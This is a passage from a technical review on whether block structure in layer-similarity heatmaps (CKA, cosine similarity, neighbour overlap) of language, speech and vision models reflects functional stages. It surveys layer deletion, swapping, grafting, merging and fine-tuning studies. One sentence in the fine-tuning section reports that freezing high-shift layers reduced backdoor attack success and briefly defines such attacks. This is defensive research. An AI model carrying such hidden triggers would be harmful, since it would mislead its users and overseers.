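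Wolfram and Schein tested the diagonal band in their matrices for 24 language models by cutting each matrix into overlapping 5 × 5 patches and reassembling random patches into 100,000 scrambled matrices. This keeps the similarity between neighbouring entries but destroys the overall arrangement. For every pair of models, the real matrix had a stronger diagonal than at least 99.5% of the scrambled ones.

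This kind of test is better suited to claims about blocks because it compares whole patterns. A version for blocks would have to preserve the usual decrease in similarity with distance between layers, since an ordinary band can also have higher similarity within groups of layers than between them.

Brown and colleagues found blocks when they compared different Pythia models with CKA. The two studies used different models and rows (all tokens in one, last tokens in the other), so the choice of measure may not fully explain the contrast. But layers could look alike in their main components while each text's neighbours change from layer to layer.

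Neighbour overlap has the opposite weakness to CKA. If a layer moved whole clusters of inputs far apart without changing which inputs are neighbours within each cluster, the overlap would stay at 1 and could miss a real boundary. It also ignores how close the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues found that as vision and language models become more capable, they increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

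### Three measures on the same speech models

Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) compared measures more directly in *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*. They computed average cosine similarity, linear CKA and the overlap of eight nearest neighbours for the base and large versions of two speech transformers, wav2vec2 and wavLM. They centered the activations first so that a common offset couldn't inflate the cosine.

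All three measures showed two blocks. The first covered about two-thirds to three-quarters of the layers, and the second usually covered the last four or five. The blocks were clearer with CKA and neighbour overlap than with cosine similarity, and neighbour overlap also showed finer structure inside them.

This is some of the best evidence that blocks can persist when the measure changes. A few extreme recordings could create a block in linear CKA, but they would have little effect on neighbour overlap. Sampling inflation also probably didn't cause the blocks in neighbour overlap, because that measure's baseline depends on the number of inputs and not on the layers' dimensions.

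The agreement among the three measures doesn't rule out every simpler explanation, because accumulation in the residual stream can make layers similar under all of them. Dorszewski and colleagues had also fine-tuned the models to recognize 35 spoken words, so the late layers may be alike partly because they all group the recordings by word.

### How the choice of inputs changes the pattern

Neighbour overlap can change completely with different text. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of 100 characters, the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers of different models became similar to one another, while the middle layers did not. In the early and late layers, neighbours tended to share the same last few characters, such as "Uc". An early and a late layer can therefore be highly similar because both represent a superficial property of the inputs.

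Researchers have raised the same problem in comparisons between whole systems. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, point out that most studies measure similarity on one dataset at a time and that the results may not hold on others. Dujmovic (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, shows by simulation that two systems can classify objects in qualitatively different ways and still have very similar patterns of distances between images, if the image set contains certain confounds.

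Categories are an especially common source of similarity. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) argues that when images span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether two networks separate the categories, and hardly measures whether they arrange the individual images alike. Restricting the images to dog breeds revealed differences between architectures that the broader set had hidden. On broad image sets, the networks with the least capacity had the highest CKA scores. The researchers suggest this is because small networks can represent little beyond what the task requires.

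The table shows how strong this effect can be, using approximate scores calculated for two hypothetical layers with 512 inputs and 4,096 dimensions. Everything the layers don't share is unrelated noise.

| What the layers share | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA | Overlap of ten neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| One group of outliers (5% of inputs, 90% of variance) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
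| Ten equal categories (50% of variance) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

In the last case, nine components separate the ten categories, and each holds less than 6% of the variance, so none is dominant. Subtracting the first component eliminated the blocks in large ResNets, but here it would leave the other eight, and CKA would still be close to 1. That test would therefore miss this cause.

Shared categories are real structure, and they may be what the late layers of an image classifier have in common. But a block that depends on them can't show whether those layers represent individual images similarly. Recomputing the heatmap on images from a single category, such as dogs, would test this without changing the network or the similarity measure.

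## Tests of whether blocks and boundaries mark changes in function

To test whether the layers on either side of a boundary do different jobs, researchers have to change the network and measure its behaviour, for example by deleting a layer, swapping two layers or replacing a layer's weights. A better estimator or cleaner inputs can make the heatmap more trustworthy, but they can't show what the layers do. If blocks are stages, the effects of these interventions should depend on where the boundaries are. They may not, because layers with similar representations can do different jobs, and layers with dissimilar representations can do the same job.

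### Redrawing the heatmap

Davari and colleagues took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained it further to produce a heatmap of their choice. The training minimized

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \ln\cosh\left(M_{ij} - M^{\text{target}}_{ij}\right)$$

The first term penalizes departures from the original network's outputs, and the second penalizes differences between the network's similarity matrix $M$ and the target matrix. During training, the researchers lowered $\lambda$ whenever accuracy fell too far and raised it otherwise.

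| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network, no target | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Researchers made a network's layer-similarity heatmap resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In another experiment, they trained wider ResNet-34s to imitate the heatmap of a standard-width network. The patterns typical of wide networks disappeared, and accuracy changed from 93.9% to 93.3% at two times the standard width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times.

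A network's accuracy therefore constrains its heatmap very little. Ordinary heatmaps can still be informative, because ordinary training doesn't optimize them. The extra training may also have changed how the network reaches its answers, in which case the new heatmap could accurately reflect the new computation.

Layers with high similarity can also differ in function. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on the same images with random labels, and with an untrained one. The early layers of all three had high CKA scores with one another, although their filters looked very different and their features weren't equally useful for classification.

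### Deleting information that barely affects CKA

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures respond to a loss of useful information. They recorded the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. At each point they trained a linear probe to classify sentences as positive or negative. The probe's accuracy was 80% with all the components, and guessing would give 50%.

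A deletion counted as detectable once the altered and original activations differed more than the activations of two BERT models trained from different random seeds did.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

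Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. The third measure is a form of canonical correlation analysis.

The component formula explains CKA's result. If only the components in a set $S$ remain, the score between the reduced and original activations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in S} p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

Raju used synthetic data in which variance falls steeply from one component to the next. Keeping only the ten largest components would leave a score of 0.9999. Deleting just the five largest lowered the score to 0.04 and debiased CKA to 0.01. Procrustes distance reacts sooner to the loss of small components because it doesn't square their variances, as Cloos and colleagues showed for a closely related measure.

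CKA did better on the opposite test, which checks whether a measure is insensitive to unimportant changes. Projection-weighted CCA scored layer 7 of one BERT model as less similar to layer 7 of another than to any other layer in its own network, whereas CKA scored the two seventh layers as more similar than layers 7 and 10 of the same model. On a larger set of benchmarks, Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the measures, and that none beat chance on one group of comparisons.

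A layer could add or destroy a lot of information in the small components without producing a boundary in the heatmap. But a probe only shows what information is available, and the model's later layers might never use it.

### Deleting and swapping layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported a more direct test: deleting one layer at a time from a trained language model. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error roughly equal to the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

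Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended this to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They either deleted a layer, letting the residual stream pass straight through, or swapped two neighbouring layers. They then compared the altered model's predictions with the original's on text from the Pile.

The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, except when the change involved a few layers near the ends. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in the Pythia models. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so the order of those layers seems to matter less than their presence.

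Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages:

- **Detokenization:** early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens and join them into words and names.
- **Feature engineering:** layers up to about the midpoint build features that describe the text, with little progress towards predicting the next token.
- **Prediction ensembling:** later layers turn those features into candidate tokens, and neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common.
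- **Residual sharpening:** the final layers remove features that add noise to the prediction, and neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

The researchers caution that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can occur at once. The layer deletions and swaps alone support only a division between the ends and the middle. The evidence for a boundary near the midpoint comes from the types of neuron and from how close each layer's provisional prediction is to the final one.

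The deletion and swap experiments included Pythia-6.9B, so Brown and colleagues' heatmap of that model offers a rough comparison. Its short early block and separate last layer fit the experimental results. Its long middle block spans the midpoint, where the four-stage account places a boundary, so if that account is right, a single block contains two stages.

In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) deleted single layers from Qwen2.5-7B, averaged the results over groups of similar layers (counting from layer 0), and found a similar pattern.

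| Layers | Average rise in perplexity when one layer is deleted |
| --- | --- |
| 0–2 and 25–27 | 312.4 |
| 3–6 | 14.2 |
| 7–12 | 4.1 |
| 13–17 | 3.8 |
| 18–21 | 42.8 |
| 22–24 | 118.5 |

Removing the middle layers again does the least damage. From layer 18 onwards, the damage increases from one group to the next, which looks more like a gradual transition than a sharp boundary before the final layers.

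### Where fine-tuning has the most effect

The strongest evidence that drops in CKA predict something about behaviour comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a particular kind of data. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, scored each layer by its average similarity to the $k$ layers on either side:

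$$\delta^\ell = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{\substack{j=-k\\ j\neq 0}}^{k}\mathrm{CKA}\left(X^{(\ell)}, X^{(\ell+j)}\right)$$

A low $\delta^\ell$ means that the representation is changing quickly around layer $\ell$.

They then fine-tuned the model on one of five datasets and ran a layer-substitution test. For each layer, they restored the original weights of that layer and its $k$ neighbours on each side, kept the fine-tuned weights everywhere else, and measured the loss on test data. If the loss was high, fine-tuning had made important changes in those layers. The ranking of layers was fairly consistent across datasets, with average correlations between 0.61 and 0.87 depending on the model.

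If fine-tuning has the most effect where the representation shifts fastest, $\delta^\ell$ and the loss should be negatively correlated.

| Model before fine-tuning | Rank correlation, range over five datasets |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | −0.84 to −0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | −0.81 to −0.90 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.72 to −0.97 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.51 to −0.96 |
| Phi-3-mini | −0.53 to −0.80 |
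| LLaMA-2-7B (base model) | −0.31 to +0.15 |

Fine-tuning only the layers with the largest shifts lowered the loss more than fine-tuning other layers. Freezing the layers with the largest shifts cut the success rate of backdoor attacks by up to 40%. These attacks train a model to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger.

Correlations this strong could partly reflect depth. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the representation shifted most between layers 8 and 14 and changed little after layer 15. Accumulation in the residual stream also makes adjacent layers more alike later in the network, so $\delta^\ell$ would correlate with any quantity that falls with depth. A useful control would test whether $\delta^\ell$ predicts the loss better than layer number does.

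The base-model result is a more serious problem for the view that blocks are stages. Pretraining presumably creates most of a model's division of labour, and chat training only adjusts it. If drops in CKA marked the boundaries of that division, we would expect them to predict more than they do when fine-tuning starts from the base model. They may instead show where earlier fine-tuning changed the model and where further fine-tuning will change it again.

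These drops probably don't come from a dominant component. Liu and colleagues used only the last token of each text, so the rows include no first tokens that could be outliers. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the first principal component stayed almost the same from layer to layer, and the second and third accounted for most of the shift. By the component formula, a stable first component raises the similarity between layers, so subtracting it should make these drops deeper.

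### Small changes with large effects

Researchers who want to shrink a model often assume that a layer matters little if its output nearly matches its input. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested this on Mistral, Pythia and OLMo. For each of 28 middle layers, they measured one minus the average cosine between a token's vector before and after the layer. They then removed the layer and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers because those are obviously important and including them would have made the measure look better.

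Layers that changed the stream more tended to matter more, but the correlation with the change in accuracy was only −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Even the Pythia correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, compared with about 96.4% for random ranking, although the cosine errors were often small.

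OLMo's layer 16 is the clearest case of block structure failing to mark a change in function. The layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream, so it would fall well inside a block in a heatmap of cosine similarities. But removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%, and to chance on one set of science questions.

Hinostroza and colleagues also proved that there is no safe threshold. For any labelled dataset without repeated inputs and any $\epsilon > 0$, they can construct a transformer with two properties:

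1. Its least active layer has a cosine score of exactly $\epsilon$, and every other layer scores higher.
2. The full model is always right, and the model without that layer is always wrong.

The construction needs later layers to amplify a tiny change made by the crucial layer. It also needs some dimensions that the final prediction ignores, where the other layers can make large changes.

How much a real layer matters also depends on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on a maths dataset and about 1% on a coding dataset. Removing Mistral's layer 23 raised maths accuracy by about 25% and lowered coding accuracy by about 6%. The cosine scores looked much the same on every dataset, so similarity between layers can stay nearly constant across tasks while the layers' importance changes.

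These results concern cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, so they don't directly test CKA. Deletion is also an imperfect measure of function, because a model may fail when the next layer receives an unfamiliar input, even if the deleted layer did nothing specialized. Still, a high score between neighbouring layers is weak evidence that either is unimportant.

### Moving weights between models

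Deleting a layer shows whether a model needs it, while grafting, which copies layers from one model into another, can show whether an ability transfers with them. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* reports a grafting test with six sets of matching models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, each containing a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained for reasoning.

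The researchers used similarity matrices to choose the layers:

1. They ran 87 maths problems through the base model and the reasoning model, and recorded activations at 11 points inside each layer.
2. They computed linear CKA between every pair of points, which gave one large matrix per model.
3. They kept the strongest 10% of scores in each row, compared the patterns of the rows, and placed every point along a single line so that points with similar patterns sat close together. They call a point's position on this line its gradient coordinate.
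4. They aligned the reasoning model's coordinates with the base model's, averaged the coordinates within each layer, and selected a run of layers whose averages differed most between the two models.

They then copied the reasoning model's weights for those layers into the instruction-tuned model, with no further training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems, 4.2 on the AIME 2024 maths competition and 5.1 on AIME 2025. Grafts of the same size that didn't overlap the selected layers lowered accuracy on average.

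The researchers also tested a simpler rule, which places the graft where CKA scores changed most. They measured the distance between each layer's row in the base model's matrix and its row in the reasoning model's, and centred a graft of the same width on the layer where this distance was largest. The gradient-based graft did better in all 18 comparisons (six models on three tests), by 0.3 to 10.8 points and by 4.9 on average. The results imply that grafts placed by the simpler rule left accuracy about 0.8 points lower than no graft.

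The comparison is evidence against using the size of a change in CKA to measure functional importance. It isn't evidence that the CKA matrix lacks functional information, because both rules start from the same matrix. It also doesn't test boundaries inside one network, because "change" here means a difference between two models at the same depth.

The selected layers also depend on the input text and on which models are compared. In three of the six models, using Wikipedia text instead of maths problems led the analysis to pick a run of layers that did not overlap with the original one. Comparing the reasoning model with the instruction-tuned model instead of the base model gave entirely different layers in all three Ministral sets. It is therefore hard to regard the selected run as a fixed part of the network.

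Copying layers 13–18 of a medical model into the general model it was built from raised the general model's accuracy on medical exam questions by 6.4 points. But putting the general model's layers 13–18 into the medical model didn't significantly change the medical model's accuracy (+0.9 points, with a confidence interval that included zero). The medical model's layers can therefore transfer some medical ability even though the medical model doesn't depend on them. This means that grafting layers and removing them can lead to different conclusions about where a function is.

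### Merging layers that look alike

If the layers in a block do the same job, fewer layers should be able to replace them. Several compression methods start from this idea, and some work well.

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, saw "patch-like" blocks in the CKA heatmaps of three language models. The first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest, so they protected these layers from merging. They worked down from the top of the network, merging each layer with the ones below it by adding the differences between their weights. Removing about 20% of the model lowered average accuracy on seven question-answering tests from 70.2% to 67.0% for LLaMA3-8B and from 66.8% to 61.9% for LLaMA2-7B. These were the best results among the methods compared.

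But the researchers chose which layers to merge by trial, not from the heatmap. After each trial merge, they compared the merged model's final hidden states with the original's, and stopped extending the group when the similarity fell below a threshold. This method would find harmless merges even if the blocks were unrelated to function, so its success is weak evidence that the blocks reflect function.

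Usama and Jung rely more heavily on the similarity matrix. To halve a model's depth, they cluster its layers into half as many groups; the layers in a group need not be adjacent. In each group, they keep the layer that changes the stream most and delete the others. They then retrain the model briefly. In 12 of 13 models, this gave lower perplexity than a standard method that deletes the layers that change the stream least.

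An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested the grouping separately, with the same retraining each time:

| How the layers were grouped | Perplexity after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| By CKA, any layers can share a group | 48.92 |
| By CKA, only consecutive layers can share a group | 82.93 |
| Into equal runs of layers, ignoring similarity | 99.63 |

Boundaries chosen by CKA did better than evenly spaced ones, which modestly supports using blocks as a guide to which layers are redundant. However, a grouping that ignored boundaries did better than both, and grouping by cosine similarity did better still, at 35.01.

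Usama and Jung call the layers in a group "functionally equivalent", but their other results contradict this. One group in Qwen2.5-7B combines layers 0–2 with layers 25–27. Predicting the next token directly from each layer gives an accuracy of 2% at one extreme of this group and 78% at the other. Functionally equivalent layers should also be interchangeable, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity was 449.88 when they kept the layer most similar to the rest of its group and 35.25 when they kept the layer that changes the stream most. Deleting layers from Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity from 6.67 to 2,280, so the remaining layers could not replace the deleted ones without retraining.

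Their main statistic is that non-adjacent layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8 were 3.6 to 15.9 times as common as adjacent pairs that similar. This is also less surprising than it looks, because there are far more non-adjacent pairs overall. The ratio would already be 4.8 in a 32-layer version of the equal-sized baseline with separate directions, which has no stages.

Successful compression shows that layers are redundant, but not that they belong to the same stage. Five layers might each perform one step of the same search, in which case they share a stage even though the model needs all five. Another five might do unrelated things that later layers can easily make up for. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues' deletions in image networks showed that some layers were expendable, but not that those layers shared a task.

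### A test that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments establishes whether a boundary reflects a change in function or a dominant component, because each of them compares behaviour with only one version of the heatmap. A better test would compare two versions:

1. Run ordinary text through a language model, compute the layer-similarity matrix from every token, and locate the boundaries with a fixed rule.
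2. Delete the rows for first tokens and other tokens with massive activations, subtract any remaining dominant component, and recompute the matrix with debiased CKA. Locate the same number of boundaries with the same rule. The model itself stays unchanged.
3. In the working model, swap each pair of neighbouring layers and record how much the predictions change. Repeat this on several tasks.
4. Check which set of boundaries better predicts the damage.

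Swapping layers is a suitable way to test whether block boundaries mark changes in function because it keeps every layer. If two layers belong to the same stage, swapping them should usually do less harm than swapping two layers on opposite sides of a boundary.

The comparison should leave out the first and last layers, as Hinostroza and colleagues did. These layers are sensitive in nearly every model, so any heatmap with boundaries near the ends would seem to predict the damage. The analysis should also control for depth and for the size of each layer's update, since swapping two layers that write large updates may do more harm regardless of their functions.

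Models are most informative when the boundaries in the raw heatmap should differ from those found after removing outliers. In Qwen3 8B, for example, the raw boundaries should fall around layers 7 and 35, where massive activations appear and disappear. Other evidence, from ordinary tokens, points to a change near the midpoint of several language models. If removing the outliers revealed a boundary near layer 18, and swapping layers across it caused unusual damage, the original heatmap would have obscured a real division.

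If the raw boundaries were the better predictors, that would suggest that the dominant component is part of how the model works, as it seems to be in LLaDA-8B, which fails completely without its largest dimension. The damage might still have come from disrupting the massive activation itself, which would be worth checking because a layer that creates one could be essential without starting a new kind of computation. If neither set of boundaries predicted anything beyond what depth and update size predict, there would be little reason to call the blocks stages.

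Usama and Jung did part of this test. They used either averages over each text or a CKA matrix built from every token to choose which layers to keep, then halved the model, retrained it, and measured its perplexity.

| Model | Share of variance in the top 5% of token positions | Perplexity, averaged texts | Perplexity, every token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 26.65 | 36.83 |
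| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 15.8% | 35.25 | 41.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4% | 32.16 | 29.86 |

Using every token helped only in Mistral, where a few positions hold most of the variance, and the improvement was only slightly larger than the variation between training runs. Those positions may carry information about which layers matter, in which case removing them would make the heatmap a worse guide. However, for these three models the averaged version also used cosine similarity instead of CKA, so the difference in rows may not explain the improvement. Running both versions with CKA, and adding a third that leaves out the extreme positions, would come much closer to settling the question.
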